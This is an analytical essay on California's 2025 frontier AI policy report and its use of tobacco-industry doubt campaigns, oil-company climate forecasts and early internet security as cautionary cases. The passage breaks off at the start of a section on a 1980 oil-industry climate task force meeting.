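# Tobacco, Energy and the Internet as Cautionary Cases in California's 2025 Report on Frontier AI Policy

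## The California report and the purpose of its three cases

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, is policy advice that Bommasani, Singer and other academics wrote for California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its examples, from March 2025, include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The report asks how a state might govern such models while experts still disagree about how dangerous they are, and it looks for part of the answer in three historical cases. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease. Oil companies forecast global warming in private and stressed doubt in public. The designers of the early internet left security weaknesses that proved hard to remove later.

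Three people led the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, and the report has 23 authors in total.

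### A veto and a request for evidence

The project began with Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener had written the bill to prevent catastrophic harm from large AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a successor, *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and keep the means to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks, add safeguards and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state agency to oversee developers. Most of this was restrictive policy, meaning rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on the development or release of a product.

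In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, though he thought smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It also ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener on the need to act early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not sign a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, though "trajectory" implies that he wanted evidence about where AI was heading as well as about past harm.

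In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the same day, the California Governor's Office named Li, Cuéllar and Chayes to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on such an analysis. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, as Engadget noted in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In December, the leads of what was now the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published an *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024). They promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer, and said the work was their own scholarship and did not represent their institutions' positions.

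The group kept to the timetable. The California Governor's Office announced the draft on 18 March in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) and invited comments. The group received more than 60 submissions, and academics, businesses and civil society organisations each sent at least a quarter.

### The evidence dilemma

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy takes its central problem, the evidence dilemma, from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also reviewed the draft of the California report. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it, particularly if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

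This dilemma applies only to risks for which the evidence is growing but still unclear: large effects on employment, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. Some experts think these dangers are decades away, while others, according to the report, expect society-wide harm within months. For scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and breaches of privacy, Bommasani and colleagues follow the international survey in treating the evidence of harm as established, and legislators can deal with those problems in the ordinary way.

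In one of the report's examples, Anthropic faced the same choice. In February 2025 it wrote that its next model might well need a stricter set of protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it did not claim to have proof that the model was dangerous, but it added the protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

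Evidence about frontier models can be missing because the science of testing AI systems is young and nobody has the evidence yet, or because only the developer has it. The second situation is an information asymmetry, in which a company knows more about its product's risks than regulators or the public do. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier AI companies hold the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. If that is right, waiting will not by itself give legislators better evidence, because the evidence may accumulate where they cannot see it.

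The California Report on Frontier AI Policy therefore recommends evidence-generating policy, meaning rules intended mainly to produce information about risk: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release. Such rules ease the dilemma because, if the feared risk turns out to be imaginary, a duty to disclose test results will have done much less harm than a ban would have. Their weakness is that a developer can publish a worrying test result and still release the model.

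Early readers of the draft disagreed about this. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reported praise from Wiener and a technology trade association. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see. He apparently thought lawmakers already had enough evidence of some harms to go beyond collecting more. This helps explain an otherwise strange complaint, since the draft warns about the dangers of waiting.

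### Why history and simulation count as evidence

If policymakers accepted only observed harm as evidence, they would have to wait for harm to occur before acting. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use a broader standard. They note that medicine relies on randomised trials but AI has no comparable scientific base, so they accept several kinds of systematic analysis. These include historical comparison, computer modelling and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. As an example, they point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

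The nuclear example supports the report's argument better than AI itself does, because physicists can predict the effects of a nuclear explosion from well-tested theory. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concedes that AI lacks a mature science of evaluation, and it cautions that test environments often differ a good deal from the real world. The example does establish the narrower point that prediction can be a sound basis for policy when good reasons support it. A legislator therefore has to examine those reasons and cannot dismiss a forecast merely because the harm has not happened yet.

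The history of the tobacco industry can show how companies, scientists and legislators behaved when a profitable product came under suspicion. It cannot show whether a language model would help somebody make a weapon, though a simulation or test may suggest an answer. Bommasani and colleagues searched the three histories for "critical junctures", moments when regulation could have changed an important outcome. They used newspapers, journal articles and government documents of the time, together with later scholarship, and drew one main lesson from each case.

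| Case | Process it illustrates | Lesson for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Designers built the first networks for a small, trusted community, and security weaknesses persisted as the network grew | Early choices persist, so build safety into early designs |
| Tobacco | Companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful and publicly disputed the danger | Require transparency about risks |
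| Energy | Companies' own models forecast global warming while their public statements emphasised uncertainty | Use companies' expertise, but verify their claims independently |

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the internet case to show path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder or less likely, and to argue that policy windows close. A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a rule more easily than it could later. The case does not depend on secrecy, because the report's evidence of early warnings includes an article published in a computing journal in 1976.

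The tobacco and energy cases both concern what companies knew about harm from their products. By the mid-1950s, independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in actual patients, so the tobacco companies were disputing harm that had already occurred. The oil companies' forecasts were mostly about future harm. That makes the energy case closer to the contested part of the AI debate, and The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses it to argue for simulation as a guide to policy.

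The lessons also depend on one another. Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency is not enough, because tobacco companies confused the public even though good evidence was available. A company can publish a great deal and still describe its own risks misleadingly. They therefore add third-party assessment, in which someone independent of the company examines its product or its claims about risk. They sum up the combination as "trust but verify". Alongside missed chances to regulate, they briefly describe rules that worked, using pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples.

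### What the authors do not claim

Comparing AI developers with tobacco companies could read as an accusation, but the report explicitly says it does not mean to suggest that AI development follows the same trajectory or incentives as the earlier industries, or that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. It notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and have published safety frameworks, which set out the level of risk at which a company will take specific precautions. It adds that only time will show whether the companies' conduct matches these declarations.

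Their main recommendation holds despite this qualification. The case for an independent check requires only that a company know more than its regulator and stand to lose money if a risk estimate comes out high, since even an honest developer can misjudge its own product. Bommasani and colleagues assume that at least these two conditions hold for AI when they advise against leaving risk evaluation solely to those with a commercial interest in the technology.

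The California Report on Frontier AI Policy notes other differences between AI and the three cases. Developers can test AI systems in isolation and control their release more than was possible with the internet, which should make early mistakes easier to correct. But while smokers can lower their own risk by quitting, nobody can opt out of the effects that widely used AI has on society as a whole.

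The report also does not argue for or against any particular bill. By July 2025 Wiener had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the Assembly, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as an attempt to put the working group's recommendations into law. The version the committee examined would have required large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, but the state would not have prescribed what the protocols contained. When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, the California Governor's Office (2025) said that the new law built on the report. Although the report endorsed no bill, its principles suited a disclosure law far better than they suited SB 1047.

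### From the March draft to the June report

Much of the historical argument was already in the March draft. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025), a hostile reading by a research group at Georgia Tech, quotes the draft on the 1976 article, on the Morris worm (a program that spread itself across the internet in 1988) and on the "missed opportunity" to secure the network. The draft also included the nuclear comparison. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted its warning about high stakes if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" are right. The final version refers instead to "those whose analysis points to" such risks, a small change that presents the warnings as analysis rather than speculation. It still states uncertainty about whether the warnings will prove correct.

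The more substantial revision concerns the division of power between the states and the federal government. Bommasani and colleagues say they updated several of the cases with this history. The final tobacco case describes how companies resisted a South Dakota proposal to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets, and how weaker federal regulation preempted the states' stronger efforts. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, matters to a state government because a weak national rule can override a stronger state one.

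The new tobacco material was also timely. In June 2025 President Trump was pressing for a spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the California Governor's Office presented the final report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). The report attributes its revisions in general to further review, feedback and the pace of change in AI, so a direct link between the moratorium and the tobacco material is plausible but only an inference.

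The revised California Report on Frontier AI Policy also says more in its historical section about rewards and penalties as tools of regulation, the incentives of auditors and regulators, and models that a company uses internally before any public release. It records some commenters' objection that AI companies are more open than tobacco companies ever were, but keeps the comparison.

A more basic objection came from the Internet Governance Project, whose reviewer denied that the missed opportunity had ever existed. He argued that nobody in 1975 could have known what a global public internet would need, and that an attempt to secure it in advance would mostly have addressed the wrong problems. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments at which they thought regulation could have changed the outcome, so in selecting these cases they already assumed much of what the reviewer denies. The value of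 the three histories as a guide to AI policy depends on whether the process that let harm grow in each case also operates in frontier AI, and whether earlier action would have helped in the original cases.

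## How tobacco companies kept a known danger in dispute

By the end of 1950, published research had strongly linked smoking to lung cancer. Five research teams had reported the association within nine months, as Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome* (2005). American cigarette packets carried no federal health warning until January 1966. Tobacco companies caused much of that delay, but doctors, scientists and Congress also contributed, and the lesson for AI depends on how much responsibility each bears.

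### What the 1950 studies found

Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, ran the British study and reported it in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients between April 1948 and October 1949. Almoners, as hospital social workers were then called, interviewed 709 people with lung cancer. They matched each one with a patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital, who had a disease other than cancer. In this case-control design, researchers start with people who are already ill and look for what in their past sets them apart from people without the illness.

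Nearly all the men smoked, so the contrast was clearest among the few who did not. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients ((647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27)). Doll and Hill did not calculate this ratio, because statisticians had not yet worked out how to interpret it, but Thun gives the same figure for the relative risk. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others. Using assumptions they called speculative, Doll and Hill estimated that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the amount smoked and was about 50 times as high for people smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day as for non-smokers.

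Interviewers who knew a patient had lung cancer might have pressed harder for a history of smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because their interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had the disease. Those patients turned out to smoke about as much as the other patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill then considered other explanations for the link between smoking and the disease. Lung cancer could not have led people to smoke, since they had started smoking before they fell ill. The researchers could also think of no common cause that would lead people to smoke and produce a tumour 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer. They also reported that patients who inhaled seemed to run no greater risk than those who did not, which did not fit this conclusion.

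Ernest Wynder began the American study as a medical student and conducted it with Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon and heavy smoker. Doll and Hill report that only 1.3% of the study's 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar age. About half the cancer patients smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Thun puts the relative risk in this study at nearly 7, which he considers too high to dismiss as bias. The percentages of non-smokers would give an odds ratio nearer 13, so the estimate evidently depends on how the patients are grouped.

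Bommasani and colleagues cite both studies, but get the details of the British one wrong. Their text credits "Doll and Bradford", and their reference list names the second author as Donald Bradford. The mistake probably comes from the British habit of treating Hill's middle name as part of his surname. For example, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), calls the pair "Doll and Bradford Hill". The reference also combines the hospital study's date, volume and page numbers with a shortened title from a paper published four years later, Doll and Hill's *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (1954). These errors do not change the argument, but a reader who looked up the title would find a different kind of study.

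### Why the finding took time to win acceptance

For about three years, little of the resistance came from an organised campaign. According to Thun, most doctors and scientists smoked. Graham had doubted that the question deserved a study. Doll and Hill had expected tarred roads and car exhaust to be to blame. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over a smaller paper on smoking and cancer because its editors did not know the method, and published it only when Wynder and Graham's larger study arrived. *Medicine and the Public* notes that earlier work based on statistical correlations had carried little weight in Britain because people did not regard correlations as a legitimate form of explanation.

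The early studies also had a real weakness because they relied on people's memories of how much they had smoked. As Mendes explains in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*, a patient with lung cancer might overestimate his smoking, while a healthy man might underestimate his. Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording people's habits first and then tracking who dies. Doll and Hill did this with some 40,000 British doctors. In the first four and a half years, the annual death rate from lung cancer among the men was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 86 for moderate smokers, and higher still for heavy smokers.

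E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society started a much bigger study in January 1952. According to Mendes, 22,000 volunteers recruited about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69, asked what they smoked and checked each year whether they were still alive. Causes of death came from death certificates. After only 20 months the results were clear enough to publish, and in August 1954 Hammond and Horn wrote that the links between regular cigarette smoking and deaths from lung cancer and coronary disease reflected cause and effect. Both men had smoked cigarettes heavily but had switched to pipes by the time they presented the findings.

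Bommasani and colleagues say this study showed a 52% higher death rate among smokers, a figure they take from David Michaels's 2008 book *Doubt Is Their Product*. The Spectator's *Smoking, Statistics, and Death* (1954) reported a larger gap, with smokers over fifty dying at almost twice the rate of non-smokers. By October 1955, 7,316 regular cigarette smokers in the study had died, 57% more than the 4,651 expected from the death rates of men who had never smoked. This final count is much closer to the 52% figure.

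Wynder and Graham also produced laboratory evidence. They painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the skin of mice for more than a year, and about half the animals developed tumours. They used a machine that imitated a human smoker, whereas earlier experimenters had burned tobacco at unrealistic temperatures. Graham told reporters that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that cigarette smoke contained something that could cause cancer, and TIME titled its article *Beyond Any Doubt*. He was talking about mice, but a prominent surgeon had now said publicly that the question was settled. The companies organised their response within weeks.

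### The companies' response in 1954

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill advised them to support science rather than shun it, because research could itself be a source of doubt. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The companies said that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer and that scientists did not agree on which was responsible. They also said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research into every aspect of tobacco and health.

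The Tobacco Industry Research Committee would spend the money. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, six manufacturers created the committee, and it offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the evidence against cigarettes. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

The committee soon began answering individual studies. In a 1955 update, Hammond and Horn reported a 90-to-one ratio of proven lung cancer between men who smoked 40 cigarettes a day and non-smokers. The ratio must have rested on very few deaths among non-smokers, so its exact value meant little, but the smokers' higher risk was plain. *Cause of Lung Cancer*, a newspaper report of the announcement, also carried a statement from the committee's chairman, Timothy Hartnett, who criticised the statistics and said that the study did not establish cause and effect.

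Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the campaign produced a scientific controversy by tying academics financially to the industry. This was manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort to make well-supported findings look unsettled. It worked partly because real doubt already existed. The statistician R. A. Fisher, for instance, suggested that genes might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his hypothesis was serious and deserved an answer.

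In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how common a hidden trait would have to be among smokers to explain their higher rate of lung cancer. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a hidden trait, not smoking, causes the whole difference. The trait must then be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If even one non-smoker in eight had it, more than 100% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. Nobody had found a trait that came close to meeting this requirement. Fisher had suggested a hidden trait before this difficulty was published, but a company that kept citing the possibility after 1959 without mentioning the difficulty was leaving out a published objection.

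### Disputing, distracting and hiding

Bommasani and colleagues write that tobacco companies "drowned out" independent research, which describes most of what happened much better than their other phrase, "suppressing independent research". Doll, Hill, Wynder, Graham, Hammond and Horn all published in leading journals. The companies did three separate things, and a rule that would have prevented one of them might not have prevented the others.

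Tobacco companies disputed findings that were already public. Hartnett's statement is an example. Taken alone, it looks like ordinary criticism of the kind any company may make of a weak study. Such criticism is deceptive when the people making it, or the people paying them, do not believe it. Some evidence of this comes from British tobacco scientists who toured American companies and research institutes in 1958. They reported home that, with one exception, the people they had met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

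Funding distracting research worked differently, because the individual studies could be sound. The industry's committee paid for much respectable work on genetics, viruses and the basic biology of cancer, but seldom for research on what cigarettes did to smokers. Each new grant allowed the companies to say that research was continuing and that a conclusion would be premature. Company lawyers also chose some of the council's "special projects" to help with lawsuits, bypassing its scientific advisers. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* lists studies designed to contradict the epidemiology as one of the industry's tactics.

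The companies also hid what their own staff had found, though the hidden material on lung cancer contained fewer new facts than one might expect. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed largely published papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The companies hid more new information about nicotine. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that his company was in the business of selling it. The company withheld research on nicotine from the Surgeon General's advisers. Twenty years later Philip Morris made one of its scientists, Victor DeNoble, withdraw a paper showing that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, and then closed his laboratory.

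The fullest official account is Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 opinion in *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, a civil case the Justice Department brought under federal racketeering law. After a nine-month trial in which the defendants could contest the evidence, she found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. She based much of this on differences between what the companies wrote to one another and what they told everyone else. An appeals court upheld the core of her judgment in 2009.

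The most famous line in this record, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson document, written five years after the Surgeon General's report. Bommasani and colleagues quote it without a date immediately after describing the events of 1954, so a reader could easily take it for part of the original plan. Its author recommended doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking's danger that was already in the public mind. The later date makes the document worse for the company, because it means Brown & Williamson planned to spread doubt about something it knew most people had come to accept.

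### The Surgeon General's report

In June 1961 the American Cancer Society and two other health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking. Kennedy gave the job to his Surgeon General, Luther Terry, who let the tobacco industry object to any proposed member of the advisory committee. The members spent more than a year reviewing existing studies and did no experiments. Their main data on death rates came from seven cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men, and Mendes notes that the American Cancer Society had supplied the data on more than half of these men.

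Surgeon General Luther Terry published his advisory committee's report on 11 January 1964. The committee found that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men and was a health hazard "of sufficient importance in the United States to warrant appropriate remedial action", but it left the choice of action to others.

American lung cancer deaths rose from about 26,800 in 1955 to about 38,900 in 1961. The companies' campaign cannot have caused much of that increase, because the disease usually takes decades to develop and most victims had started smoking long before 1954. The harm from the delay came later. According to Mendes, the death rate from lung cancer peaked in 1990 among men and began to fall among women only in 2003.

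### How much disclosure would have changed

If a law had forced tobacco companies to publish their internal research in 1954, the research would have confirmed what the public could already read about lung cancer. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes Surgeon General Leroy Burney testifying in 1957 that excessive cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The same year, U.S. News & World Report's *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* gave a mass readership the odds, which were 1 in 275 for a non-smoker and 1 in 10 for someone who smoked two or more packs a day. Cigarette consumption per person kept rising until 1963.

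That is a strong reason to doubt that disclosure alone would have done much, but a manufacturer's admission that its product kills people is more persuasive than the same claim from a critic, because the manufacturer has every reason not to make it. An admission would also have ended the dispute that newspapers kept reporting. Public opinion did respond to an authoritative verdict. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Between those polls, Terry's committee had examined the available evidence and told the public what it showed, without publishing any secret documents.

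Disclosure would probably have made more difference on addiction than on lung cancer. The 1964 committee called smoking a habit and declined to call it an addiction, and no Surgeon General formally concluded that it was one until 1988. Yeaman had put that conclusion in writing in 1963. If the committee had seen what he had seen, the companies would have found it harder to argue for the next quarter of a century that smokers simply chose to smoke. Addiction is therefore a clear case of information asymmetry, and it suits Bommasani and colleagues' purposes better than lung cancer, on which outside researchers led and the companies' own chemists mostly followed.

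The record does support the report's view that transparency is not enough. In the 1950s, there was no body that could weigh the published evidence and that people would believe. Third-party assessment filled that gap in 1964, a decade after the main studies became public.

### The 1965 labelling law

In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, issued a rule requiring cigarette packets and advertisements to state that smoking was dangerous to health and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced this rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required each packet to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. The new warning did not mention cancer or death, and advertisements did not have to carry it.

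The law also had a preemption clause, which barred state and federal bodies from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on cigarette packets, or any such statement in advertisements until mid-1969. The tobacco companies had publicly opposed warnings, but if a warning had to appear, a mild national label that ruled out all others was about the best result they could hope for. The label also helped them in court, where they could tell a jury that the smoker had read the warning and kept smoking. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1969 version of the law blocked some claims that companies should have said more in their advertising, but not claims of fraud.

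Bommasani and colleagues present the episode as a defeat for the states, relying on Susan Wagner's 1971 book *Cigarette Country* for South Dakota's skull and crossbones. But South Dakota's measure was only a proposal, and the most advanced of the stronger rules that Congress set aside came from a federal agency. Calling the label the first regulation of the industry is also wrong, since several states had banned cigarette sales altogether in the decades around 1900. The basic point survives, because a weak national rule did close off stronger ones just as the official evidence became overwhelming.

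The House of Representatives passed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the spending bill. An attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill failed in the autumn. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and called for legislation to override them. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had enacted no general ban on state AI laws by the end of 2025.

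The 1965 tobacco law and the 2025 moratorium both involved preemption, but the parallel is loose. In 1965 Congress required a weak warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring stronger ones. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without putting any federal safety standard in their place. It was also much broader. The tobacco law limited what states could require on packets and, for a time, in advertisements, but states could still tax cigarettes and restrict where people smoked. The moratorium would have covered most laws aimed specifically at AI, including some already on the books. Bommasani and colleagues mention a Utah law that requires certain chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and a Colorado law that gave developers a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

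The evidence was also stronger in 1965, when Congress had an official finding that cigarettes killed people and still chose a weak remedy. No comparable finding exists for the most severe risks of frontier models. A legislator could reasonably prefer one national AI rule to fifty state rules, and Bommasani and colleagues accept federal action if it protects consumers comparably well. By that test, the 1965 label was inadequate, and the moratorium was even less adequate.

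### Whether stronger warnings reduce smoking

Bommasani and colleagues also say that the mild label "inhibited" larger changes in smoking behaviour that stronger warnings could have achieved. This claim about what would have happened under a different decision needs evidence that stronger warnings work. Relevant evidence comes from a 2016 review, cited elsewhere in the same passage, in which Seth Noar and colleagues gathered studies that had followed smokers or whole populations while countries strengthened their warnings, usually by replacing text with pictures. People noticed the new warnings more and knew more about the risks afterwards. Many of the studies also found more attempts to quit, or less smoking.

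Such studies have trouble isolating the effect of the warning, since governments often raise taxes or restrict smoking indoors at about the same time. Randomised trials avoid this problem. In a 2016 trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either picture warnings or the standard text on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone without smoking for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. David Strong and colleagues published a smaller trial in 2021, which lasted three months and had 357 participants. Smokers thought worse of cigarettes when their packets carried graphic images, but they did not smoke less.

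So stronger warnings probably help a little. Nationwide, a gain of two percentage points in short-term quitting would mean many more people quitting, which gives the claim about lost opportunities some support. But nearly all of this research is about twenty-first-century warnings with large colour photographs. The Federal Trade Commission's 1964 rule required only blunter text. South Dakota's skull and crossbones is closer to what researchers have tested, though nobody knows how smokers in 1966 would have reacted to it.

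Other measures from the period may have mattered more. From 1967 federal regulators required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give time to anti-smoking messages, and consumption per adult fell in the late 1960s. After Congress took cigarette commercials off the air in January 1971, the free anti-smoking messages mostly disappeared too, and consumption rose again for a while.

### Lawsuits, documents and the 1998 settlement

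For forty years, smokers who sued tobacco companies almost always lost. Juries tended to think the smokers had known the risk, and the companies could outspend them. Two events in 1994 changed this. Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and the companies' usual defence, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, did not apply to a state. The same year, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received thousands of pages that a paralegal named Merrell Williams had secretly copied from Brown & Williamson's files.

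*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on internal industry documents to 1995 and describes some later findings. For example, a 1989 planning document showed that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work. They promoted the codes anyway to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments.

Most of the documents came out through litigation. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages before it settled in May 1998, and the national agreement that followed required them to put documents on public websites. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens to Understand, Expose and Counter* traces the University of California, San Francisco collection, which researchers still use, to these cases. Bommasani and colleagues credit litigation with bringing "the requisite information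 to light". This is largely right about the companies' intentions but less accurate about the danger of smoking, which had been public for decades. It also leaves out Williams, whose role supports the case for the whistleblower protections they recommend.

The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 ended the states' cases. Bommasani and colleagues say that 52 state and territory attorneys general signed it with the four largest companies. The 52 represented 46 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. Bommasani and colleagues estimate the payments over the first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion, while the usual estimate for the jurisdictions that signed was about $206 billion. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for roughly $40 billion, so the upper figure looks like a total for all fifty states, not just the 46 in the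 agreement. Both estimates were projections. The payments rise with inflation, fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, and have no end date.

Smokers paid for much of the settlement, because the companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the agreement. The increase also discouraged some people from smoking. States could use their share of the money as they liked, and most spent only a small part of it on helping people quit. They also gained a financial interest in the industry's survival, since their settlement income depended on cigarette sales.

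The agreement did more direct damage to the industry's ability to spread doubt. It dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies, and Kessler's 2006 judgment barred the companies from recreating them in another form, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes. She also ordered the companies to publish corrections about the effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. The companies fought over the wording for eleven years, and the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

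## How oil companies' climate forecasts differed from their public statements

In 1965 Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, warned its members about climate change. He said that burning coal, oil and gas was adding so much carbon dioxide to the air that by 2000 it might cause "marked changes in climate beyond local or even national efforts". He took the prediction from *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a new report by President Johnson's science advisers. DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech* (2018) reproduces the passage. Bommasani and colleagues treat the oil industry's history as a case of information asymmetry, but the industry got this early warning from the government.

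### The 1968 report to the American Petroleum Institute

API soon paid for its own review, which Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute delivered in 1968. They covered six air pollutants and told API that carbon dioxide was the only one "proven to be of global importance to man's environment", according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. They considered fossil fuels the best explanation for the rise in carbon dioxide and thought significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000. They admitted they were "unsure" what long-lasting pollutants were doing to the environment but warned that the damage could be severe, according to International Coal News.

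Bommasani and colleagues count this as groundbreaking research by major energy companies, which gives the companies too much credit, because Robinson and Robbins were consultants summarising other people's science. Bommasani and colleagues also put the phrase "serious environmental damage on a global scale" in quotation marks, but it is probably not Robinson and Robbins's wording. It appears without quotation marks in a summary of their report by the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group that supports legal action against fossil fuel companies.

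The review was obscure but not secret. It was presented at the World Petroleum Congress in 1971. Mother Jones' *What Big Oil Knew About Its Products' Climate Risks* reports that Carroll Muffett, a lawyer who began looking into the industry's early knowledge in 2008, kept finding it in the footnotes of other papers.

Robinson and Robbins's carbon dioxide forecast was too high. Bommasani and colleagues report that the pair thought a 25% increase by 2000 realistic, but they give no baseline. International Coal News gives the forecast concentration as 400 parts per million (ppm), which is 25% above 320 ppm, roughly the level in 1965. The observatory at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 ppm in 2000, so the actual rise was about 50 ppm, or 16%, rather than 80 ppm. The concentration did not reach 400 ppm until 2015. If the baseline were instead the pre-industrial level of about 280 ppm, the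 forecast would have been too low, since carbon dioxide had risen 32% from that level by 2000.

API asked for a closer look at carbon dioxide, and in 1969 Robinson and Robbins sent a supplement with a lower forecast of 370 ppm. They also estimated about 0.5°C of warming by 2000. The Center for International Environmental Law points out that both figures proved very close to the actual values. Robinson and Robbins based the temperature estimate on published modelling by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at a federal laboratory.

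### Laurmann's warning about economic growth

The American Petroleum Institute (API) set up a task force on carbon dioxide and climate in 1979. According to its *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980), six people met at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 29 February 1980, including representatives of Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio. John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer working as a consultant, gave the main presentation.

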